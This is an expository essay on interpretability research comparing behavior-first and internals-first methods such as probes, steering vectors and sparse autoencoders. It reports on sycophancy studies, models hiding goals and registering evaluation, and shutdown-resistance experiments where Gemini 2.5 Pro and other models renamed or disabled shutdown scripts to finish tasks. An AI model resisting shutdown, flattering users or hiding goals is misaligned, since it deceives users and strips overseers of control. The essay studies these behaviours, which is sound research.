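# Behavior First or Internals First: Choosing Interpretability Tools for AI Models

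## Two starting points for studying a model

Interpretability research studies what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. Today it mainly studies large language models, the networks behind chat assistants, which predict what comes next in a text. Developers design the procedure that trains such a model but do not specify what it learns, and methods for explaining the result have lagged behind what models can do, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Researchers who want to know whether a model is safe have two starting points. In behavior-first (or top-down) work, they start with something the model does, or a concept they can name, and look for what corresponds to it inside the model. In internals-first (or bottom-up) work, they break the model's internal activity into parts without naming a target, then work out what the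 parts mean and do.

Suppose we want to know whether a new assistant flatters its users. Flattery is a form of what researchers call sycophancy, which is agreeing with users or praising them more than the facts warrant.

A behavior-first study has to make that question precise enough to score. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) gave models sums and simple factual questions, along with an answer that the user claimed to believe. If the user thinks that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, that is sycophantic agreement. If the model calls the user brilliant, that is sycophantic praise, and one reply can contain both. Agreeing with a user who says 6 is genuine agreement. The researchers kept only questions that the model got right when nobody suggested an answer, so that they would not mistake ignorance for sycophancy. They then compared the model's internal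 activity on replies that showed a behavior with its activity on replies that did not, and added the average difference to its activity while it was answering. Pushing toward sycophantic agreement made the model endorse more false claims but left genuine agreement and praise almost unchanged. Praise could also be increased on its own. The original question therefore covered two separate behaviors, and fixing one may not fix the other.

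An internals-first study would start by recording the model's activity on a large and varied body of text, without looking for flattery in particular. Researchers would then train a sparse autoencoder on the recordings, which is a second, smaller network that rebuilds the activity from a few active units out of a large learned set. These units, called latents, can number in the millions. For each latent, a person or another language model would read the passages that activate it most strongly and summarize what they share. One summary might be "effusive praise of the reader". Researchers would still have to test whether that latent affects the assistant's replies. This approach can answer the flattery question only if such a latent turns up, but it may also reveal something that nobody had thought to ask about.

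### Activations, features and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes them in a series of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In a large model, an activation has thousands of numbers, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one token to another, and blocks called MLPs transform the information held at a single token. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, where researchers often measure activations.

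A feature is a property of the input or of the model's state that the model represents and uses, such as "this text is in French" or "the user has stated an opinion". The literature uses the term more loosely. Barez and colleagues do require that a feature have a causal effect on behavior, but Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the term to any subspace of a model's representations and treat what the subspace means as a separate question for experiment.

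An entry in the list, called a neuron, often doesn't stand for a single feature. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers therefore look for directions, meaning fixed patterns across many neurons. The linear representation hypothesis is that features are directions in activation space and combine by addition. In superposition, a model packs more features into a space than the space has dimensions, so the features overlap. Elhage, Olah and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

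A toy case shows the drawback of storing more features than an activation has entries. Here, activations have two entries, and the model has three features to store: flattery along (1, 0), French text along (−0.5, 0.87) and arithmetic along (−0.5, −0.87). These directions are 120 degrees apart, the widest equal spacing possible for three directions in a plane. We read a feature's strength by multiplying the activation by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the products.

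| What is present | Activation | Flattery reading | French reading | Arithmetic reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| French at strength 2 | (−1, 1.74) | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Both at strength 2 | (1, 1.74) | 1 | 1 | −2 |

When one feature is present, only that feature's reading is positive. If a second is also present, both readings drop to half their true values, and arithmetic gets a large negative score even though the text has nothing to do with it. Superposition works only if few features are active at a time, so a sparse autoencoder is designed to find explanations with few active units.

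A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a named concept. Given enough activations labeled "flattering" and "not flattering", a probe in the toy case would learn to compute something like the flattery reading and compare it with a threshold. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) applies probes of this kind to whole layers and to single attention heads. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and the model may not use it. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from activations to change what the model does. Adding 3 × (1, 0) to the arithmetic activation (−0.5, −0.87) gives (2.5, −0.87), which raises the flattery reading from −0.5 to 2.5. Researchers would need an experiment to find out whether this makes the reply more flattering.

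Two directions can be compared by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Vennemeyer and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.99 between sycophantic and genuine agreement in the early layers and about 0.07 by layer 25. Both behaviors repeat the user's answer, so they can look identical from outside, but the later layers represent them differently. Vennemeyer and colleagues saw the same pattern in several model families, but a behavior with a single name may correspond to one direction in one model and two in another. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions and gives a cosine of 0.84 between the two steering vectors in a Gemma model and −0.11 in a Llama model. In Llama, a vector built for one kind also had much less effect on the other.

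The choice of examples also matters. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the most effective sycophancy direction came from example replies that explicitly conceded and apologized for the supposed mistake, rather than from replies that only switched answers.

### Three distinctions that cross

People in this field tend to conflate three contrasts: bottom-up versus top-down, supervised versus unsupervised, and black-box versus white-box. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists the first two as separate ways of sorting methods.

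Behavior-first and internals-first approaches differ in what the researcher is trying to find. In the terms of Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher can identify the roles of a network's components or identify components for given roles. Black-box tools have access only to a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change its activations or weights (the fixed numbers set by training). Supervised and unsupervised methods differ in whether they learn from examples that someone has labeled with the right answer.

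A probe for sycophancy is white-box and supervised. It is also behavior-first, because someone chose sycophancy before training the probe. Sharkey and colleagues criticize probes for this reason, since they can find only concepts that researchers were already looking for. But a method can target a named concept without using labels. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) prompted models to consider the amount of some concept in a passage, recorded the activations and extracted a direction, mostly without labeling the passages. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes whose labels are unknown. On that view, a probe and an autoencoder latent can be the same sort of object, and the difference is whether researchers name the concept before or after training.

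| Method | Target named beforehand | Access | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored test for flattering replies | Yes | Black-box | Yes |
| Probe for sycophancy | Yes | White-box | Yes |
| Concept reading, as in Zou and colleagues | Yes | White-box | Mostly none |
| Sparse autoencoder, latents interpreted one by one | No | White-box | None |
| The same autoencoder, searched for sycophancy | Yes | White-box | None in training |
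| Open-ended automated red-teaming | No | Black-box | None needed |

The fifth row is common in practice. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) selected latents whose text descriptions related to sycophancy and tracked their activity through a model's written reasoning. The study was behavior-first, although the dictionary came from unsupervised training.

The last row deserves more attention than it usually gets. Red-teaming means provoking a model to find bad behavior, and an AI agent can now do it. *AuditBench* (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and had an investigator agent question a model over several turns before predicting its hidden behavior. An agent that only talks to the model is running a black-box search with no fixed target. (Some automated audits are more directed. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes Petri, a well-known auditing framework, as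 a tool for testing hypotheses about misalignment that a researcher specifies.) An undirected search therefore doesn't require looking inside the model, so starting from internals can't be justified just because only an undirected search can find what nobody expected. That justification needs the stronger claim that some unexpected properties show up in activations or weights but would not come out in conversation, however long and inventive.

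Papers use "top-down" and "bottom-up" inconsistently. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses them roughly as this discussion does, with top-down methods starting from predefined concepts and bottom-up methods recovering structure without strong assumptions about meaning. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) calls both probes and sparse autoencoders bottom-up, and reserves "top-down" for language models that describe activations in words. *UniCog* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) classes probing as top-down, along with its own method, which borrows its sparse layer from sparse autoencoders. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) applies both terms within autoencoder research, where bottom-up means going from a latent to its meaning and top-down means going from a concept to its latents.

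Circuit research is the most confusing case to classify. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and the connections between them that together perform a computation. In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, Shou and Guan (2026) classify circuit analysis and causal tracing as bottom-up, as many authors do. But although the units are small, the standard procedure is behavior-first, because the researcher begins by picking a task that the model can perform. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) started from the fact that models give way to a user's stated opinion, and traced the effect to a small set of early attention heads. Disabling those heads reduced sycophancy substantially and left factual accuracy largely intact.

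### Where the terms came from

The practice predates the terms now used for it. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers between 2016 and 2019 used probes to test whether a layer's activations held information about syntax or sentence length. Others had inspected single neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks or line length.

Olah and colleagues turned the second habit into a research program. They compared their work to early microscopy and proposed spending thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. They made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different models. One of their examples is now commonly used to argue for studying a model without looking for anything specific. InceptionV1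 contains units that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and coarse detail on the other, apparently to find the edges of objects against a blurred background. The researchers had not expected such a feature and were at first puzzled by its function.

Three years later, Zou and colleagues gave the name "representation engineering" to a top-down alternative. They took the contrast from cognitive neuroscience, where what they call the Sherringtonian view explains thought by connections between neurons in circuits, and the Hopfieldian view explains it by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. They placed mechanistic interpretability, which grew out of the circuits program, on the Sherringtonian side. They argued, partly on philosophical grounds, that an account built from small mechanisms may miss the phenomena that matter for safety, such as honesty or power-seeking, because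 complex systems have properties that do not appear in their parts.

That dispute was about the size of the unit, which also determined the order of work, but the two are now separate choices. A latent of a sparse autoencoder is a direction across a whole population of neurons, so the method should count as Hopfieldian, but most authors call it bottom-up because no one names the concept in advance. Some internals-first work decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) does this on the grounds that activation-based methods approximate what a layer does with functions of a different form from the model's own.

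### What "first" can mean

Saying that behavior or internals should come first can mean one of three things. The weakest claim is that researchers should do one kind of study before the other. For example, a team might test its assistant for flattery in the first week and examine its internals in the second.

The order of the two approaches doesn't determine how the budget is divided between them. A laboratory could start every investigation with behavior and still devote nine-tenths of its effort to internals. Behavioral tests are fast and need little more than running the model and comparing its outputs with a reference, as Barez and colleagues note, while mechanistic analysis takes computing power, researchers' time and slow iteration.

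The most consequential claim is about which result should prevail when two disagree. Suppose a scored test finds no flattery, but a probe for flattery fires on a third of the same replies. The test may have been too narrow, or the probe may be detecting ordinary politeness. Knowing which study came first doesn't settle this. Joshi and colleagues offer a better guide, a ladder borrowed from causal inference, which they illustrate with refusals of harmful requests. If activations predict refusal, researchers may conclude that refusal is decodable at that layer. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they may conclude that intervening there has an effect under the conditions they tried, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism. A claim about what would have happened on one particular prompt needs still stronger evidence. By this standard, a probe or a latent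 with a convincing description stays on the lowest rung until somebody intervenes on it.

One potential advantage of studying internals is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability. Barez and colleagues observe that behavioral tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. However, they also note that a mechanistic explanation may capture one pathway and miss others that produce the same behavior. Finding no sign of a capability inside the model is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the search was complete.

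All of this concerns findings about safety, which most interpretability findings are not. A safety-relevant property is a disposition, objective or internal state that would change a judgment about whether a model is safe to train further or deploy. InceptionV1's odd edge-finding units were a real discovery, but nobody would withhold an image classifier because of them. A latent for flattery doesn't count by itself either, because a model needs some representation of flattery to summarize a novel about courtiers, and it may never flatter anyone. Properties that would count include a disposition to flatter at the expense of the truth, a trained-in objective of winning approval, or an internal state that represents a conversation as a test and makes the assistant more candid during it.

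Findings about mechanisms are harder to classify. The attention heads that Chen and colleagues found explain a fault already visible in the model's answers, so they may help developers repair it without changing the verdict on the model. The separation of agreement from praise comes closer to changing that verdict. A developer who had trained away agreement with false claims, and measured nothing else, might approve an assistant that still praised its users excessively. But a tester who scored praise separately would have caught this from the replies alone.

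## The case for starting from behavior

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks more or less completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Neel Nanda and colleagues, explains why the team gave up that goal, describes its current approach, and urges others to adopt it. The team now chooses a problem that bears on the safety of advanced AI, finds a version it can study in today's models, and uses whatever solves it, including methods that don't involve looking inside the model.

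### Proxy tasks and method minimalism

The team uses "North Star" to mean a stepping-stone goal, such as being able to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. Nobody can measure progress toward that directly, because the systems don't exist yet. Researchers therefore pick a proxy task that they can attempt on current models and can clearly fail at. For hidden goals, some researchers can train a model to pursue a secret goal while others, who don't know the goal, try to discover it. A proxy is good if succeeding at it should convince researchers that they are closer to the North Star.

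The team's rule for attempting the task, method minimalism, is to start with the methods that take the least effort. Researchers can change the prompt, read the reasoning a model writes before it answers (its chain of thought), train a probe, add a steering vector, or write the first few words of the model's answer and let it continue. They develop something more elaborate only after these methods fail.

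The team adopted the rule partly because it regretted how it had evaluated sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 working on them and judged them mainly by how sparsely and accurately they reconstructed activations, without knowing what a given error implied about their usefulness. It learned more from trying them on practical tasks, where several results were disappointing. Its favorite example of the alternative comes from Anthropic, whose researchers used a simple steering vector to counteract Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

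The pragmatic program allows researchers to start from internals, but it is stricter about which evidence should prevail. Google DeepMind allows curiosity-driven projects, with a time limit (the team aims for two weeks) and a task at the end to check the findings. That task has to test something other than interpretability's own concepts. On this view, a latent that seems to represent being tested is weaker evidence than a vector, built from prompts about testing, that makes the model blackmail people more often.

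The team calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and does not want it to stop. It claims only that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good on other work. Barez and colleagues list pragmatic interpretability as one of six research orientations and consider none of them best for every purpose.

### The argument from complex systems

Some months earlier, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) had taken a harsher view in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They think the field should assume that mechanistic interpretability will not work out and should give it fewer resources. They start from the same argument about complex systems as Zou and colleagues. They point out that meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and that few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

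Proponents of starting from behavior also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave things out. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while such an explanation fills perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph really captured what the model does, a much smaller model could presumably do the same job. The explanation will tend to omit the unusual cases, where many of the risks lie.

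Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to past results in the field. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision. In 2020, researchers set layers of the network to random values and found that some of these maps barely changed. In 2021, others found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when they tried a second dataset. A DeepMind team spent months tracing one ability in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the components it identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop.

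The argument about size is weaker than it looks. It rules out a paragraph that could stand in for the whole model, but a paragraph might still explain why the model did one particular thing, just as a meteorologist can explain one storm. If brevity loses the unusual cases, the top-down alternative has the same problem, since a single direction averaged over some examples is about as brief as a summary can get. The record is better evidence, but the BERT case mostly shows the risk of checking a finding on only one dataset, which people who start from behavior can also do.

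### From a behavior to a direction

The standard white-box method for someone who starts from behavior is the difference of means. To study the assistant that may flatter its users, the researcher first defines flattery narrowly enough to score, then collects examples with and without it that are otherwise as similar as possible. Vennemeyer and colleagues, for instance, varied praise independently of whether the user's claim was correct. They also included phrases such as "perfectly adequate", which have the grammar of praise but are not sycophantic, so that wording alone would not identify the sycophantic examples.

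Next, the researcher runs the model on every example, records the activation at one layer and one position in the text, and subtracts one average from the other:

w = (1/n₊) Σ h(x₊) − (1/n₋) Σ h(x₋)

Here h(x) is the activation for example x, the first sum runs over the n₊ examples that show the behavior, and the second runs over the n₋ examples that do not. The result, w, is a direction in activation space.

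To test w as a probe, the researcher scores new activations with h · w, as in the toy flattery case. The score should be higher when the behavior is present. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example with the behavior outscores a randomly chosen example without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. To test w by steering, the researcher replaces h with h + αw while the model is answering, where α sets the strength, and counts how often the behavior occurs. The researcher then repeats the steering with random vectors of the same length. If those change the behavior as much as w does, the experiment has shown only that the model is easy to disturb.

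Suppose activations have three entries. Flattering replies have an average activation of (3, 1, 1) and plain replies an average of (1, 1, 1), so w is (2, 0, 0). The flattering average scores 6 and the plain average scores 2, so the threshold halfway between them is 4. Subtracting w once from (3, 1, 1) gives (1, 1, 1), the plain average.

Now suppose the researcher carelessly used only long flattering examples, and the third entry tracks length. The flattering average becomes (3, 1, 5), the plain average stays at (1, 1, 1), and w becomes (2, 0, 4). The halfway threshold is now 16.

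| Reply | Activation | Score with (2, 0, 0), threshold 4 | Score with (2, 0, 4), threshold 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and plain | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 6 |
| Long and flattering | (3, 1, 5) | 6 | 26 |
| Short and flattering | (3, 1, 1) | 6 | 10 |
| Long and plain | (1, 1, 5) | 2 | 22 |

The spoiled direction separates the first two rows, the only kinds of reply in the researcher's data, more widely than the clean direction does, but it gets the other two rows wrong. Steering would also look successful, because subtracting (2, 0, 4) from a long, flattering activation removes the flattery along with the length. Comparing the spoiled direction with random vectors wouldn't expose the problem, since it does have a large and specific effect. The researcher could find the problem only by testing replies that separate length from flattery.

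### How often this goes wrong

Length is only one possible explanation. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) also lists syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as common differences between two sets of prompts.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether answer format can mislead a steering experiment, and found that it can. The researchers built vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". With that lettering, the vectors moved four models toward the intended answers. The researchers then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. Under all five reassignments, the vectors favored the old letter more strongly than the intended meaning, and under two of them they pushed the models away from the intended meaning. On a dataset about good and bad actions, however,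 the vectors mostly followed the meaning. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) took a precaution against this problem by randomizing which letter stood for the behavior before computing any vectors.

Sycophancy has a less obvious confound, which is agreement in general. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, subtracted activations recorded before a Llama model agreed with users from those recorded before it disagreed. Adding the resulting direction cut agreement by 89% on topics where the model had been agreeing with either side, such as cats versus dogs. It also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. The model had initially agreed with both kinds of statement more than 90% of the time, so different starting rates don't explain the gap. The direction therefore reflected both sycophancy and general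 agreement. A tester who checked only whether the model still endorsed false claims would have missed the drop in agreement with true ones.

Even with carefully matched prompts, the researcher still has to choose the wording. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, computed probe directions for detecting whether a model registers that it is being evaluated, using 36 pairs of framings around identical task text. Two directions from the same pair, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a cosine of about 0.37. In one family of four models, the choice of framing determined whether larger models appeared to register evaluation more (a correlation of 0.94 with size) or less (−0.82). Adding more tasks can't fix this, but averaging over many framings helps.

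A direction can also appear to work by chance. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that predicts when a model will abandon a correct answer because the user objects. In a pilot with 52 examples, the difference of means reached an AUROC of 0.81 on the same data used to compute it. Activations in that model have 1,536 entries, so with this few examples the method can separate almost any arbitrary labeling. When they tested each question with a direction computed from the other questions, the AUROC fell to 0.53. With more data, the best AUROC was 0.58 in one model and 0.55 in the other, and the 0.55 was no better than the same procedure achieved with shuffled labels. The procedure itself worked, since it perfectly detected whether the user had objected. The study tested only two very small models at one position in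 the text, so larger models may well have such a direction.

The comparison with random vectors is just as necessary. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, steered two models against sycophancy and also tried ten random vectors at the same strength. In Gemma 2 27B, the random vectors had almost no effect. In Qwen 3 32B, they also reduced sycophancy, and their effects varied so much that the intended vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations larger than the random average. Some of the apparent success in Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction.

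These failures are evidence against careless use of the method more than against starting from behavior, and in each case another test with a clear right answer exposed the problem. The subtraction takes one line of code, but these failures show that a trustworthy result also needs held-out questions, several wordings, shuffled labels, random vectors and examples of the behavior that should survive.

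### Why Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided shutdown

Method minimalism calls for trying something that takes even less work before computing any direction. The team's main example is an investigation from earlier in 2025. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. This looked like a drive for self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes the interpretability team's search for the cause in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

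The team gave the model a simulated computer and told it to solve a series of math problems, fetching each one with a command and submitting all the answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that the next use of the command would shut the machine down, so obeying would stop the model from finishing. The researchers counted an episode as compliant only if the model's next action was to use the command. By that strict standard, it complied in 7% of 1,000 episodes. Many of the other actions were innocent, such as submitting answers early or saving its work.

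When the user's message warned that a shutdown notice might appear and told the model to comply, compliance rose to 84%. In the remaining episodes, the model's actions included trying to rename the shutdown script or make it impossible to run. The researchers read its chain of thought in those episodes and found that whenever it failed to comply, it had written that it needed to complete its main task, or at least not lose its progress. This suggested that the model had two instructions from the same user and no way to tell which mattered more.

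The researchers tested this hypothesis by editing the prompt. They told the model that allowing shutdown took precedence over every other instruction, and that it should keep using the command. It complied in all 1,000 episodes. It also complied every time when they added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, which should provoke a survival drive if anything would. Compliance was again 100% when they restored the original instructions but asked for shutdown only after the problems were done, which removed the conflict. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every episode, both with the clarified prompts and in the version without a conflict.

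The researchers formed their hypothesis by reading the model's reasoning and tested it by changing the prompt, without examining the model's internals. The test gave them causal evidence, which is more than a probe for "self-preservation" would have supplied by itself. The reasoning also revealed a second possible influence. In 89% of the episodes in which the model failed to comply despite the advance warning, its reasoning included uncertainty about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge.

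Google DeepMind concludes that this environment is too confounded to reveal a survival drive, but allows that a mild preference for self-preservation could still be there. Some readers thought this conceded too little. A long-standing worry about advanced AI is that a system with almost any goal will resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. On that view, a model that avoids shutdown to finish its math problems is behaving exactly as predicted, and a firmer instruction merely outweighs the tendency. One of the researchers replied that avoiding shutdown for the sake of an assigned task, which clear instructions can prevent, differs from a general preference for staying on that a model carries across situations. The experiments showed no sign of this general preference but could not rule it out, and people who worry mainly about models avoiding shutdown to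 finish a task have no reason to feel reassured.

The explanation also may not extend to other models. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), the published version of Palisade's work, reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Clearer instructions changed behavior there too, yet some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. DeepMind's team found that Palisade's clarified wording worked less well than its own, so the prompts may explain part of the difference in results. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests that most of the results from twelve of the thirteen models are, if anything, evidence against widespread resistance. Confusion about instructions is a well-supported explanation of Gemini 2.5 Pro's behavior in one setting,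 but the most resistant models would need their own investigation.

### The premises and the objections to them

The pragmatic argument has four premises. Researchers easily fool themselves, feedback from tasks is the best protection against this, simple methods often solve those tasks, and partial understanding is enough to make models safer. If these are true, a researcher who cares about safety should usually start from a problem in a model's behavior rather than wait for a complete account of its internals.

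Relying on feedback is vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people optimize for it. Google DeepMind raises this objection to its own approach. A lie detector that detects only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, could get an excellent benchmark score while missing every strategic deception. The hidden-goal exercise has a similar weakness, because in one version the investigators had the training data, and some could succeed through a sophisticated search for suspicious documents. The DeepMind team recommends that researchers keep looking for flaws in their own proxies and replace any that no longer track the North Star.

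That advice is sensible, but it leaves out how anyone would notice the problem. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also solve the proxy but fail on the real objective. The spoiled direction in the table didn't meet this condition. Its score on the original data was perfect, but "this reply is long" explained that score as well as "this reply is flattering" did. A further behavioral test would have distinguished the two explanations, so Goodhart's law doesn't show that researchers must begin with internals, only that they have to think of length before they can test for it.

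Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers using probes find only what they thought to look for. Simple methods may be enough to answer existing questions but do nothing to uncover new ones. The shutdown study partly answers this complaint, because researchers could read in the chain of thought that conflicting instructions were to blame without having guessed it in advance. But they knew which episodes to read because the model had already visibly misbehaved, and the method depends on the model writing down what influences its behavior. Google DeepMind accepts part of the complaint. It describes sparse autoencoders as powerful tools for discovering things nobody was looking for, but recommends them less for studying something specific.

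A commenter on the team's announcement took the complaint further, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse science had they considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from incremental work. The team itself grants that undirected research might produce the most important insights and wants some of the field to pursue it, but expects researchers to do too much of it because they enjoy it. It also describes Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic as an exception to its advice. That group tends to explore freely and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. One project there began with the vague question of what "the Assistant" is, and went a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction that seemed to represent that character.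 DeepMind's team doubts that the project would have succeeded if it had begun with a proxy task. It attributes the group's success to unusually good judgment and early access to new models, which most researchers lack. If that is right, the team's advice applies to typical researchers and is not a general truth about how discoveries happen.

A different objection to the claim that partial understanding is enough is that, over time, better scores on the metric become the only progress that counts. Researchers who work with a model's internals need extra computing, tooling and time, and they have to compete with people who only edit prompts. Their lines of research will therefore tend to survive only if they beat prompt editing on the metric, whether or not they teach us anything about the model.

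The team replies that understanding can itself be the task. In one project it supervised, researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from and noticed that the two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back over its work. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at judging when. To test this, they let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This result mattered because the researchers had predicted it from a specific claim about the model.

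Kelkar and colleagues found that in Qwen, existing vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge reduced sycophancy about 98% as much as a vector built for that purpose, even though the two kinds of vector were nearly at right angles. This gives developers a second tool for reducing sycophancy, but researchers can't tell from the scores whether the model normally uses either direction. They also have to account for the fact that random vectors reduced sycophancy somewhat in this model.

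## The case for starting from internals

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. It appeared in the same month that Google DeepMind's team, which had given up that goal, announced its pragmatic approach. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI, but the views are his own. He compares testing a model's behavior to debugging a program by having it print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, and together they may mislead. A debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the program's internal state, often exposes several wrong assumptions at once, including some the programmer didn't know they were making.

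### Right behavior, wrong reasons

A model can do the right thing for a reason that will later fail. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a classifier scores well on similar photographs, and its answers don't show how it reached them. Gao has the same worry about methods for making models safe. A developer who adjusts a model until it stops misbehaving, without knowing why the adjustment worked, can't tell when the fix will stop working, just like someone who flips settings in broken software until it runs. Gao also expects future systems to look very different from today's, so he wants knowledge that will carry over to them.

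The fish example doesn't by itself show that researchers have to look inside the model, because once they suspect it relies on the fingers, they can find out by testing it on a photograph of a fish on a plate.

The problem is harder when two models give the same answers on every test. Suppose two assistants correct users' false claims throughout a thousand test conversations, none longer than twenty messages. The first would correct a false claim at any point, but the second gives in after forty messages. Their scores are identical, so no analysis of the scores can distinguish them. In general, when two models agree on every input that testers have tried, the testers can't conclude anything about how the models behave on other inputs unless they assume something about how the models work.

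How much this matters depends on what triggers the difference. Suppose we describe each conversation by thirty yes-or-no properties, such as whether it is long or whether the user mentions a deadline, which gives about 1.07 billion combinations. If a flaw appears only when three of the properties have particular values, one random combination in eight will trigger it, so testers will soon find it. If it appears only when all thirty have particular values, a million random tests have about one chance in a thousand of finding it. Ordinary users would rarely trigger it either, but someone who knew the combination could trigger it whenever they liked.

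Examining their internals can distinguish the two assistants, but only if the relevant mechanism is already active. If the second assistant tracks the length of every conversation, and that count affects whether it agrees, a researcher could find the connection by studying only short conversations. If the mechanism is inactive until the fortieth message, activations recorded from short conversations will contain no trace of it, and only the weights will differ.

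### Flaws nobody has imagined

Anyone who thought of testing long conversations could also tell the two assistants apart by their behavior. The case for internals therefore depends mainly on flaws nobody has thought of, since auditors can't write a prompt or train a probe for those.

Sharkey and colleagues argue that such surprises are likely because models often solve problems differently from people. One of their examples is a small network that learned to do modular addition, or clock arithmetic, with a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect, so nobody would have built a probe for it in advance.

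Anthropic's interpretability team argues that starting from internals can save researchers time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) write that they want to examine a model with "as few assumptions as possible". A simple probe may be enough to check a hypothesis, but the team expects that coming up with the hypothesis will often be the hardest step, especially as models become more capable. Researchers who have to try many guesses lose even more time if each one is slow to check.

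In their best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. The researchers had expected the model to improvise and choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They believe their studies revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they call this a subjective judgment because they did not register their guesses beforehand or run a blinded comparison.

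The couplet supports only a narrower version of the argument, because the researchers had already chosen to study rhyming and only their search for an explanation was undirected. An auditor who fears an unimagined flaw doesn't know which behavior to study. Even without examining internals, an AI agent can search without a target by talking to the model. The auditor wants internals to provide something closer to a catalog of what the model represents, compiled from a wide range of text.

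### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers usually build such a catalog by training a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models into Understandable Components* describes an early one that decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Anthropic later reported identifying how Claude Sonnet, a model already in public use, represents millions of concepts.

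Once researchers have recorded the model's activations at a chosen layer, the autoencoder processes each activation h in two stages. Its encoder calculates how active each latent is:

aᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

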